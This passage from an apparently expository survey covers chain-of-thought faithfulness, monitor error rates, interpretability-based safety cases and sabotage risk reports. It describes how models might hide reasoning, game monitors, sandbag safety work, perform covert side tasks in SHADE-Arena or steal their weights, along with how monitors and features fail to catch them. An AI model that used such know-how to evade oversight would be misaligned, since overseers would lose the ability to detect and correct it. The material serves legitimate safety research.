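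The rate depended heavily on the scoring method. Across all the models, it was 69.7 percent with the judge and 82.6 percent with a second method that began with a search for key phrases. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the two figures were 53.9 and 97.3 percent. The phrase search accepted any chain with words like "the professor believes", even if the chain mentioned the opinion only to dismiss it, whereas the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint.

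Critics of these experiments object to their definition of unfaithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, because a network's computation may not reduce to a step-by-step narrative, in which case every chain has to omit something. But a hint that changed the answer is important, and readers may rely on the text to include it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

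*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions, without planted hints. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is A older than B?" and "Is B older than A?", and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments probably did not determine the answer.

### Tasks that require written steps

A model can use a hint such as "the professor thinks it's A" without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in its written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that chains of thought are much more informative when the task is too hard to do without them. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes one of the DeepMind tests, in which a model had to solve a hard science problem while making its reasoning appear to be about a different science. Monitors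 almost always detected the real subject.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) applied this idea to the hint experiments. The researchers used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which models can't easily guess, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. They then gave the model one of 131 clues to the answer. If it answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue.

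Some clues contained the answer, while others required a calculation. To find out which clues required written steps, METR measured the probability the model gave to a clue's solution when it had to reply immediately. METR classified a clue as trivial if this probability was 99 percent or more, and as requiring a chain of thought if it was 1 percent or less. All three clues that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial.

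METR also distinguished between mentioning a clue and showing the work. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model invented the dream, so its reasoning fails the strict standard Anthropic had used. It passes METR's relaxed standard because it contains every major step from the clue to the answer. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written steps, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. Models still often failed the strict one, even on complex clues.

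These runs were somewhat artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time, so METR wrote a prompt to make models use them, which may also have led the models to write about them more. The results held up when METR made modest attempts, using other prompts, to get models to hide their reasoning.

### Influences missing from necessary reasoning

Even when a model must write out steps to do a task, a particular factor may influence its answer without being written down. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with medical records. The open model Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions, using 22 facts about each patient. The researchers kept only cases in which the model gave the right diagnosis less than 1 percent of the time without a chain of thought.

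They then removed one fact, such as the patient's sex, and sampled many new answers. If p₁ is the chance of a correct answer with the fact and p₀ the chance without it, then at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers must have depended on the fact, assuming that its presence doesn't make the other routes to the right answer more common. If the model is right 50 percent of the time with the fact and 40 percent without it, R is 0.2. A chain of thought that includes the main influences should then use the fact as a reason in at least a fifth of the correct answers.

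R averaged 19 percent for the patient's sex and 24 percent for a note in the record about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The chains of thought almost never used either as a reason. The model could not reach the answer without writing, so it could not have been justifying an answer it already had.

Most of the influence of the patient's sex and the thyroxine note must have come through the chain of thought, by shifting what the model wrote without appearing there as a reason. The researchers tested whether the model had instead used the written steps for something else, such as converting laboratory values, and added the patient's sex at the end. They took chains written without the fact, stopped them at the point where the answer had settled, and only then inserted the fact. This produced about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine note.

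Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence will show up reliably in a model's written reasoning only if the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it. That would reconcile their results with those of Emmons and colleagues, whose models had to reason at length about the subject they were hiding. Bürger and colleagues tested only harmless behaviour, in models with at most 31 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether planning a deception requires that much dedicated reasoning.

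### The case for monitorability

Many safety researchers now ask whether a chain of thought helps to catch misbehaviour, and no longer whether it is a complete account. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The evidence can include the system's actions as well as its reasoning. A monitor is usually another language model that reads this evidence and flags suspicious cases.

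Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect chains of thought to be monitorable. The first is that models need written steps for the hardest tasks, which may include the most severe harms, such as sabotage that requires planning and avoiding detection. The second is that models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't have to. For example, models that exploited flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack". That tendency is less dependable, because a model could lose or override it. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring as an additional layer of protection, and warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when a model can do the task without writing out its steps.

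### Checking a claim and measuring a detector

A sentence such as "I ruled out the other diagnoses because of the hormone level" is a claim about one run of the model, and there may be no way to check it. Even the thyroid experiment can't check it, because it shows that at least 19 percent of the correct answers depended on the patient's sex, but not which ones.

Measuring a monitor's error rates is much easier, because researchers can create cases where they know the right answer. METR planted clues and used OpenAI's o3 model as the monitor. It read the problems and chains of thought, without the prompts, and decided whether the solver had used a clue. The monitor caught 99.3 percent of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the runs without one. It still caught about 99 percent of the runs with clues that required no written steps.

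A monitor can achieve such rates even if much of what it reads is false, as long as the text differs reliably between honest and dishonest runs. The story about the dream is untrue, but it is good evidence that the model didn't solve the problem honestly.

A common score combines both error rates. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor flags by the share of good cases it doesn't flag. METR's monitor would score 0.993 × 0.962 ≈ 0.96, while a monitor that flags everything would score 0.

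Even when a monitor has good error rates, most of its alarms can be false if the behaviour of interest is rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 runs involve the behaviour. With METR's rates, the monitor would catch 99 of them and also flag about 3,800 other runs, so only about one alarm in 40 would be correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the system try again, as Korbak and colleagues note, but not if it leads directly to an accusation.

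### What the error rates depend on

Error rates depend on the model, monitor, behaviour and test cases. METR's monitor wrongly flagged only 0.05 percent of innocent runs during development, but 3.8 percent on new and more varied prompts. In the example with 100,000 runs, about two in three alarms would be correct at the 0.05 percent rate.

The number of test cases also limits what a test can show. If a monitor catches all of 300 independent cases, researchers can be 95 percent confident that it would miss no more than about 1 percent of similar cases. Tests with planted clues, however many, show how well the monitor would detect sabotage only if models write about sabotage in a similar way to how they write about the clues.

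Longer outputs are often easier to monitor, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares two current models, Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash, at similar output lengths. Training a model to reason more briefly can therefore remove evidence. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. A judge rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 for being understandable and containing every step needed for the answer, an approach introduced in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). The average rating on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Such ratings are easy to collect, but a judge who looks for missing steps may not notice that the reasoning omits something that influenced the answer, such as the patient's sex in an otherwise complete diagnosis.

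Training that rewards agreeable reasoning is a more serious threat. If a model gets higher rewards when its chain of thought looks harmless, it may learn to change the text without changing its behaviour. Korbak and colleagues warn that this can happen indirectly, for instance if people see the reasoning and their reactions to it influence later training. They therefore make no recommendation on whether companies should show chains of thought to users.

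Anwar and colleagues studied a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks under pressure from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4 percent of the cheating and had a false-alarm rate of 2.9 percent, so it rarely raised an alarm whether or not the model cheated. Further training that rewarded the model when its reasoning helped to predict its output raised the share caught to 37.4 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 3.9 percent. The monitor stayed the same, so an error rate measured before a round of training may not apply after it.

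### Measurements on current models

Error rates can also go out of date as models become more capable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the frontier models AISI tests before release, some faster than expected. One is the need to write steps down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while earlier models had managed only problems of about 6 minutes.

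This weakens the argument from necessity, since a 20-minute problem that once required a chain of thought may no longer require one. It doesn't show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use, although *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) quotes safety researchers who had said in September that the model reasons less in visible text.

Models may also be gaining control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented their lack of control as reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning will find it hard to hide anything from a monitor. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can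 increase this control, and that models with better pretraining can do more without a chain of thought. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

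## Breaking a written explanation into testable claims

A paragraph of explanation usually makes several claims, some much easier to check than others. If we split the paragraph into single claims and test each with an experiment that would come out differently if the claim were false, we may be able to keep the expressiveness of free text without taking it on trust. A claim that passes is only as well supported as the evidence the test uses, which could be another analysis, the model's behaviour or its internal state.

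### Checking a narrative against a graph

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that explains circuits to non-specialists. ELIA uses a small cross-layer transcoder to trace circuits in OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes a narrative about the resulting graph and then lists the narrative's factual claims. A program compares claims about numbers with the stored data, and Qwen judges whether the more abstract claims are plausible.

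Of the 308 claims in the circuit narratives, 297 passed, meaning that they agreed with the graph, which may itself misrepresent OLMo-2. Qwen also wrote the labels for the graph's features, so when a narrative mentions a feature for country capitals in layer 4, the check only confirms that Qwen repeated its own label. Another claim was that the early layers encode the basic elements of the text. Qwen marked it as verified partly because it fitted a "well-established general principle", which is not evidence about this model.

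The check does catch misreporting, since 9 of 68 claims failed in the narratives about saliency maps. Eidt and Feldhus also removed the traced features and paths from the model, which changed its output much more than removing random ones. This is evidence that the circuits affect the output, but it doesn't test the sentences written about them.

### Testing each claim on the model

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) test an explanation's claims by running the model being explained. In their method, FAX, a language-model agent answers questions about another network. The agent plans which explanation tools to use, runs them, drafts an answer, tests the claims in the draft, and writes a final version.

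The networks in their main experiment play Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Suppose the draft states that the network made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron. The agent first looks at where the claim came from. If the source was SHAP or the agent's general knowledge of the game, the claim needs a test. The agent can then remove the iron from the game state and run the network again:

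- If the network now does something else, as the claim predicts, the claim is supported.
- If it still makes the pickaxe, the claim is contradicted.
- If the edit was invalid or the result is ambiguous, the claim is unresolved.

The agent can make up to three such calls per claim. It keeps supported claims in the final answer, removes or rewrites contradicted ones, and either omits unresolved ones or states them as uncertain.

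Only two tools are allowed at this stage. One edits the game state and reports the network's action. The other searches for a small edit that changes the action, and runs the network on an edit before accepting it. Kim and colleagues call these tools inherently faithful because running the network shows whether their output is true.

That guarantee covers the tool's output, such as "without the iron, the network moves left", but not the whole sentence in the draft. The test supports the claim that the action depended on the iron in this state, but not the claim that the network "prioritised" anything.

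A contradicted claim may also be true if another cause is enough to produce the same output. In the earlier example x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃), changing any single feature at (1,1,1) leaves the output at 1. The agent would therefore reject the claim that x₁ mattered, although x₁ alone guarantees the output. Changing x₁ and x₂ together would reveal the dependence, but the agent has to think of that test.

### Results on Crafter

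Kim and colleagues trained three networks with different rewards. Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for progress towards diamonds, Item Hoarder for a larger inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Two of these networks can take the same action in the same state for different reasons, so an explainer that has information only about the game should do badly.

The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a network, a game state and a question such as "When will the model sleep?". An evaluator model reads an explanation and writes five predictions. Each prediction consists of an edit to the game state and the action the network should then take if the explanation is right. The explanation's score is the share of predictions that match what the network does.

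| Source of the explanation | Score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 506 |
| Agent with tools, no fixed workflow | 0.18 | 5,958 |
| FAX workflow without claim tests | 0.17 | 14,855 |
| FAX workflow with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | not reported |
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | not applicable |
| FAX | 0.46 | 38,663 |

All the explanations written by language models received near-perfect ratings for fluency and relevance, so those qualities would not have helped a reader pick out the better ones.

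Asking the agent to reflect on its draft made almost no difference. On the same drafts, testing the claims raised the score by 0.22 more than reflection did and gave the better result in 34 of the 41 scenarios. The researchers did not compare FAX with an agent that ran the network equally often without testing particular claims, so some of the improvement may come simply from having more facts about the network.

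The score of 0.46 means that more than half of the predictions drawn from the explanations failed, not that 46 percent of the statements were true. With a smaller evaluator, FAX's score fell to 0.28, though it remained higher than the alternatives' scores. The predictions also depend on the explanation, so an explanation that describes a few simple edits may score well more easily than one that describes a broad strategy.

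The researchers also used three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where guessing would score about 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. The language model could guess that high glucose predicts diabetes, and the classifier had learned the same thing. When the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important feature, the language model's score fell below that of FAX, which stayed at about 0.7. An explanation can therefore predict a model's behaviour well on familiar tasks without containing any information about that model.

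### Editing one clause and steering

FAX tests claims about how inputs affect actions. A description from a natural language autoencoder contains claims about an internal state, so testing them means changing that state. Šekrst and Geld propose doing this one clause at a time, but they did not try it.

We could replace the clause about the model deciding to soften bad news with "the model deciding to state bad news bluntly" and leave the rest of the description, about words like "sorry", unchanged. As in the rhyme experiment, the reconstructor converts the edit into a difference vector Δ.

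If Δ is close to zero, the reconstruction did not depend on the clause, so a good reconstruction score does not support it. Šekrst and Geld would mark the clause as unverified rather than false. If Δ is larger, we would add a multiple of it to the model's activation while the model writes, for example, a letter rejecting a job applicant. If the clause is correct, the letter should be blunter. For comparison, we would also push the activation equally far in random directions, since a strong push in any direction might damage the letter's polite phrasing.

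As with the rhyme, the edit may make the letter blunter even if the original description was wrong. Suppose that activations had only two entries, one for apologetic words and one for gentleness, where 0 is neutral. If the activation is (3, 0), the model is using apologetic words but the activation contains nothing about gentleness, so the description is wrong. The edit still gives Δ = (0, −1), and adding 2Δ to the activation produces (3, −2), which may well make the letter blunter.

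Removing the direction would be a better test than adding to it. For the activation (3, 0), setting the second entry to zero changes nothing, so the letter stays the same and the clause fails the test. If the activation were (3, 2), the same edit would remove the gentleness, and the letter should become blunter.

### What a pass leaves open

If the clause passes this stricter test, we would know that the state helps make the letter gentle. But, as with the edit from "rewarded" to "penalised", several accounts of the state would fit. It might be a stored instruction (if the prompt told the model to be tactful), a belief that the applicant will be upset, or just a disposition to use mild words.

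Further tests could rule out some of these accounts. If the state is a stored instruction, it should disappear when we delete the instruction from the prompt. If it is a belief about the applicant, it should weaken when we add to the prompt that the applicant has already accepted another job and will be relieved.

Šekrst and Geld recommend that NLA reports put the clauses that identify a state and the clauses that characterise it in separate fields. They would treat characterisations as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test, and an audit would record only those that had passed. They also recommend reporting the error rate on claims that people can check against the text, as a lower bound on the error rate for the other claims. This figure is useful as a warning, but it isn't really a lower bound, because the two error rates need not be related.

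### Building the vocabulary into the model

Instead of looking for a test for each sentence, researchers can restrict explanations to a vocabulary that the model was trained to use. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They compiled a list of concepts before training and placed a concept module between the model's last layer and its output. The module splits the final activation into three parts,

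h = k + u + ε,

where k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself, and ε is whatever remains. The score of each possible next word is then a sum of separate contributions. Suppose that the concept "football" contributes 2.0 to the score of the word "goal", the other named concepts 0.5, the unnamed ones 1.0 and the remainder 0.3. The total is 3.8, and setting "football" to zero in the module will lower it to exactly 1.8.

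Madsen and colleagues define an attribution as faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement means that it predicts the effects of interventions to within a chosen tolerance ξ:

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

An intervention is valid if training prepared the model for it. Clamping a feature to five times its observed maximum, as in the "unsafe code" experiment, would not normally be valid. Steerling learned to write by filling in masked words, so replacing an input word with a mask is a valid way to test whether that word mattered.

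The design did not guarantee validity. After the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered towards them. The researchers then added training in which the model had to respond to steering. During this stage, a judge's average rating of how strongly the chosen concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

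An attribution can meet both conditions even if the concept has the wrong name. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The calculated effect of changing it would be correct, but the label would be incomplete. They therefore assess labels separately, using a judge model to rate how well each label fits the words its concept promotes. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

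The exact arithmetic also covers only the last step of the computation. For the Dallas prompt, it might show that a concept for state capitals raised the score of "Austin", but not whether the model had first identified Texas. Madsen and colleagues do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

### The cost and the limits of a fixed list

Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 percent. Differences in compute and training data make it hard to tell how much the concept module contributed to the differences in scores. In matched experiments on smaller models, the researchers found that the module had a small effect on how performance improved with compute, and that this effect did not grow with scale. But dropping ε, which forced every prediction through the concepts,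 reduced the model's capability enough that they kept ε in the final version.

The concept module accounts for about 88 percent of the output scores. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so it doesn't measure how much the named ones explain. Anyone who wants to know what an unnamed concept stands for has to label it afterwards, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

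The list has 33,732 labels, and nearly all of them are topics. Only eight concern alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. More labels would cover more topics, but even a complete list could not express how the concepts are related. For example, "arithmetic" and "calculator" may both be active whether a model relies on a calculator or ignores it because it has already worked out the answer.

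### Which sentences can become tests

A sentence is easiest to test if it names something researchers can change and implies what should happen when they do. The table gives examples from this section and earlier ones.

| Sentence | Possible test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The network made the pickaxe because it prioritised iron. | Remove the iron and run the network again. | Whether the network has priorities |
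| The concept "football" raised the score of "goal". | Set the concept to zero. | Whether "football" is the right name, and why the concept was active |
| The model worked out 491 before it used the calculator. | Copy in the earlier state from a run on a different sum, and see whether the final answer changes to match that sum. | Whether it noticed that the calculator was wrong |
| The model decided to soften the bad news. | Remove the direction for gentleness. | Whether the state is a decision, a belief or an instruction |
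| Nothing else affected the answer. | Change every other factor, alone and in combination. | Any factor that nobody tried |

Testing the calculator claim requires an interchange intervention. Even a claim about the order of internal steps can be tested this way if researchers know where the network represents the relevant state. Claims about what did not matter are harder to test because they imply a separate test for every alternative. In a small network, a verifier can sometimes cover all the alternatives at once by proving that a set of features is sufficient to determine the output, but in a large language model researchers can only test a sample of them.

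Researchers have to replace words such as "decided", "believed" and "wanted" with something measurable, as with "planned" in the couplet. Passing the test then supports only the replacement, which readers can easily miss if the original sentence appears in the final explanation marked as verified. Printing the tested version, such as "when we removed the iron, the network did something else", would be safer.

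A method that leaves out every claim it cannot test may remove the claims about motives that an investigator most wants to follow up. The report should therefore keep unresolved claims and mark them as untested.

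## Interpretability in published safety cases

In one of the *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Roger Grosse of Anthropic outlined a hypothetical safety case that relies on explanations of a model's internal states. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for future models that could cause catastrophic harm, for instance by helping to make biological weapons or by replicating on their own. Grosse was most concerned about sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines its developer's safety tests, monitoring or other work. He thought it was probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world, so the sketch relies on monitoring and experiments. He wrote that the sketch did not fully deal with the risk of sabotage.

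### The argument and its checks

The developer finds features in the model's activations, using a sparse autoencoder or a similar method. It monitors features of high concern, such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan, whenever anyone inside or outside the company uses the model. If these are active more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. Features of medium concern, such as one for deception, matter only in some contexts, since deception may be appropriate when the model is playing a character.

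The main claim is that the model cannot sabotage the company or undermine oversight without triggering this monitoring and a detailed analysis of the session. This claim depends on several narrower ones.

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The developer has found the features that indicate harmful intent. | Label features automatically, and see which ones are active when researchers instruct or perturb the model to behave badly. |
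| Sabotage requires these features to be active. | Switch them off in model organisms and see whether the harmful behaviour stops. |
| The model's good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests. | Steer features to change whether the model treats a situation as a test, and see whether its behaviour changes. |
| The model cannot deliberately keep the features inactive. | None yet. |
| The method as a whole catches misaligned models. | Have one team build a misaligned model that is meant to escape detection, and see whether another team catches it. |

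A model could learn to keep the features inactive if training rewarded this, so Grosse rules out training on any feature that the safety case needs. Grosse thought that a model without such training would need an implausible degree of control over its own activations to do the same, but accepted that a real safety case would have to justify this claim. One reader proposed testing it by asking Claude for a travel guide to San Francisco that activates its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, and seeing whether larger models do better.

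### Features that are almost never active

A feature of high concern must almost never be active in ordinary use, or the developer would have to withdraw harmless models too. If a model has ten million conversations and the developer tolerates activations in five of them, the feature may be wrongly active in at most one conversation in two million. To be 95 percent confident of this before release, the developer would need about six million harmless test conversations with no activations. METR's chain-of-thought monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent at its best, which would mean 5,000 false alarms in ten million conversations.

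Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, a researcher who commented on the sketch, pointed out that this rarity also makes the features hard to find and label. A sparse autoencoder only learns features that occur in its training data, and automatic labelling needs examples of text that activates the feature. Data from ordinary use won't contain such examples if the model never intends harm there.

Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways to get some:

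- Researchers could learn the features on a version of the model from before its safety training and hope that they carry over.
- They could record the model's activations on transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write.
- They could prompt the model to behave badly, though a safe model should refuse to do anything catastrophic even when told to.
- They could steer the model towards bad behaviour, perhaps with related features.

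All of these require a feature found in one situation to work in another. A model may represent a hidden flaw in code differently when reading about it than when secretly inserting it. Goldowsky-Dill thought that researchers could gather enough evidence to make such a transfer likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. Features of medium concern, such as deception, are easier because they also occur in harmless settings, such as when a model lies in a party game. Researchers could look for a deception feature there and then test whether it is also active when the model gives false assurances about code.

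Grosse agreed that finding features of high concern was an open problem and suggested that a rule combining several features might work better. For example, an alarm could go off only when a feature for harmful plans is active and a feature for attributing thoughts to a fictional character is not. This would avoid false alarms when the model writes a thriller. However, a claim about a combination of features is more complicated than a claim about one, and the rule adds a new way to fail, because a model that treated its own harmful plan as part of a role would not set off the alarm.

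### Does sabotage require the known features?

Another critic questioned whether switching features off in model organisms could show that sabotage requires them. Suppose sabotage can result from either of two internal states, A or B, and every model organism happens to use A. Switching off A will stop the sabotage in all of them, but a deployed model that uses B will never trigger a monitor for A. Yavuz found a similar case on a small scale, in which two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each change a model's answer. The critic also expected the test to weaken as models became more capable, because they would have more ways to commit sabotage.

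A third commenter was more optimistic, on two conditions. If a single feature proved necessary for sabotage in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and researchers had found it with very little tuning on those cases, the commenter would be more than 80 percent confident that it would catch any particular attempt. Catching 80 percent of attempts would reduce the risk by a factor of five if the developer shut the model down after each detection. But the commenter doubted that researchers would find such a feature and worried that it might cause too many false alarms.

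The contest between two teams tests all these claims together, but only on misaligned models that people know how to build. Goldowsky-Dill thought that training models on poisoned data was feasible, but that realistic models that scheme on their own initiative would be hard to make. It would be risky to wait until the first real schemer is caught and study it instead.

### Claude Opus 4: no significant use of interpretability

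A year later, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4, which was already in wide use. It concluded that the model posed a very low but not completely negligible risk of sabotage that contributes to a later catastrophe. The document was called a risk report rather than a safety case. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explained that in other fields, the term "safety case" often implies rigorous methods backed by decades of statistics, which AI safety does not have.

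Anthropic (2025) states in the full report that its audit of the model's alignment did not use interpretability tools "in any significant way". The conclusion is based instead on the model's unreliability at long tasks, more than a dozen kinds of behavioural test, monitoring inside the company, and experience with earlier models.

Only the model's own written reasoning mattered as an explanation. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Opus 4 succeeded in 26 percent of attempts when it could reason in a hidden scratchpad. It never succeeded when it used its normal reasoning and the monitor could read that reasoning, because it kept mentioning the side task despite instructions not to.

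This result holds even if the reasoning is incomplete, because the test only had to show that the model could not keep the side task out of its text. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4's reasoning often left out influences on its behaviour, and that some of its training had probably discouraged it from revealing harmful information there.

Anthropic also listed the claims that the conclusion depends on, with examples of events that would undermine each one. None of the claims is about features or circuits. One example is the release of a competitive model that does far more of its reasoning outside text people can understand. Anthropic expected that such a release would usually require a full revision of the report. The conclusion would therefore still hold if Anthropic lost all its interpretability tools, though it might not if models' reasoning became unreadable.

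Anthropic expected interpretability to become more useful as models became better at deliberately undermining tests. Bowman said that working on a real model had changed the team's priorities. For example, the work showed that an interpretability method they had neglected could make part of the argument much stronger. Bowman also thought it increasingly doubtful that developers could argue that models were safe because they lacked the ability to cause harm, since models without monitoring could already do "a lot of quite scary things".

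### Claude Opus 4.6: an investigation and a steering test

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 again put the risk at very low but not negligible. Its argument now used interpretability in two ways.

The first was an open-ended investigation. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks looking for signs of misalignment, by hand and with partly automated tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, reports the main findings. Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that this work would have found misaligned goals that were active in many contexts, but did not think it likely that it would have found misalignment limited to contexts the researchers had not studied.

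Goldowsky-Dill's problem arises here too. If someone had poisoned the training data so that the model misbehaved only after a particular phrase, the relevant features might never have been active during the investigation. Anthropic also considered its wider case against such context-dependent misalignment somewhat weaker than its case against a consistent hidden goal, so the interpretability evidence was least informative about the kind of misalignment for which more evidence was most needed.

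The second use resembled the steering test in Grosse's sketch. Anthropic regarded test awareness as the biggest challenge for its assessment. It used steering vectors to suppress features that might make the model believe it was being tested, and ran most of its important evaluations both with and without this suppression.

If the model behaves well in both conditions, its good behaviour may not depend on recognising the test, or the vectors may have failed to remove that awareness. To tell these apart, researchers need a separate measure such as NLA descriptions, which also contain errors.

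### How Anthropic checked its methods

Anthropic tested its auditing methods on models that it had deliberately made to misbehave. Human investigators identified the problem in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. An automated audit, which tests a model's behaviour in simulated situations, found 7 of 10 odd behaviours in a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also identified all four misaligned Claude Sonnet 4 models as less well aligned than the ordinary versions. In another exercise, a person working with an automated agent distinguished three sabotaging models from two harmless ones.

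These are good results for the audit, but they don't show how much interpretability adds. Two of the exercises tested the automated behavioural audit, and researchers had made extensive efforts to hide the problem in only one. All the models were also weaker than Opus 4.6. To measure what interpretability adds, researchers would have to run the same audits with and without it, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for NLAs.

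Anthropic also had little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is a complete account of how the model reasons. The report makes the narrower claim that Opus 4.6 does not use its text to hide long chains of reasoning. To check this, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. Paraphrasing should have destroyed any code hidden in the exact wording. The test covered only mathematics, though Anthropic argued that models stand to gain more from such a code there than in most other subjects.

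METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the report and thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

### Would the conclusion stand without interpretability?

Anthropic considered eight ways in which sabotage by Opus 4.6 could lead to catastrophe. For each one, it rated how much protection came from the model's lack of inclination to attempt it and how much came from monitoring. Interpretability contributed to the judgement about the model's inclinations, along with behavioural tests and observations of real use, but was not rated separately.

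The conclusion would probably still be supported without the open-ended investigation, because no part of the argument depends on that investigation alone. Losing the steering test would weaken the argument more, since the behavioural evidence would be more open to the objection that the model knew it was being tested. Anthropic would still have its observations of real use, which don't raise the same problem.

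How much interpretability would help also depends on the type of sabotage. A model trying to steal its own weights would have to carry out a series of difficult steps, and monitoring might catch it at any of them. If it instead deliberately did slightly worse work on safety research in general, each action would be simple and easy to mistake for an ordinary weakness. Anthropic rated monitoring as weak protection against this and relied mainly on evidence that the model was not inclined to do it. Better interpretability would therefore help most with this kind of sabotage, but it would have to detect a motive in routine work.

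Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers sabotage under the same headings as part of a broader assessment.

### Claude Mythos Preview and after

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model available only to some customers. It considers separately whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic judged the risk very low but higher than for earlier models.

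Anthropic gave less weight than before to the model's similarity to its predecessors, because the increase in capability was larger than usual. It also took some reassurance from interpretability work on recent models, but said the amount of that work was limited.

The system card for Mythos Preview contains more detailed work on features. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to identify causally important features. The labels included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the researchers also searched the activations for signs that the model was aware of being tested but had not said so, then suppressed this awareness to see whether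 the behaviour changed.

These labels resemble the features of high concern in Grosse's sketch, but the researchers used them to study the model's behaviour. Grosse's rule would need a feature that is almost never active when the model behaves well. A feature for "security bypass" probably wouldn't qualify, because it could be active whenever a user asks for legitimate help with computer security.

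By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second general Risk Report. Anthropic's best tests of whether models could automate AI research had also saturated, according to the post, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to show what the models cannot do. As developers lose evidence that models are incapable of serious harm, they have to rely more on evidence about what the models are inclined to do.

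### Google DeepMind's inability argument

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 that a model cannot scheme, which they define as secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. They test whether the model can get around oversight and whether it can reason about itself and its situation. They argue that a model that can't do these things in the tests almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming in real use.

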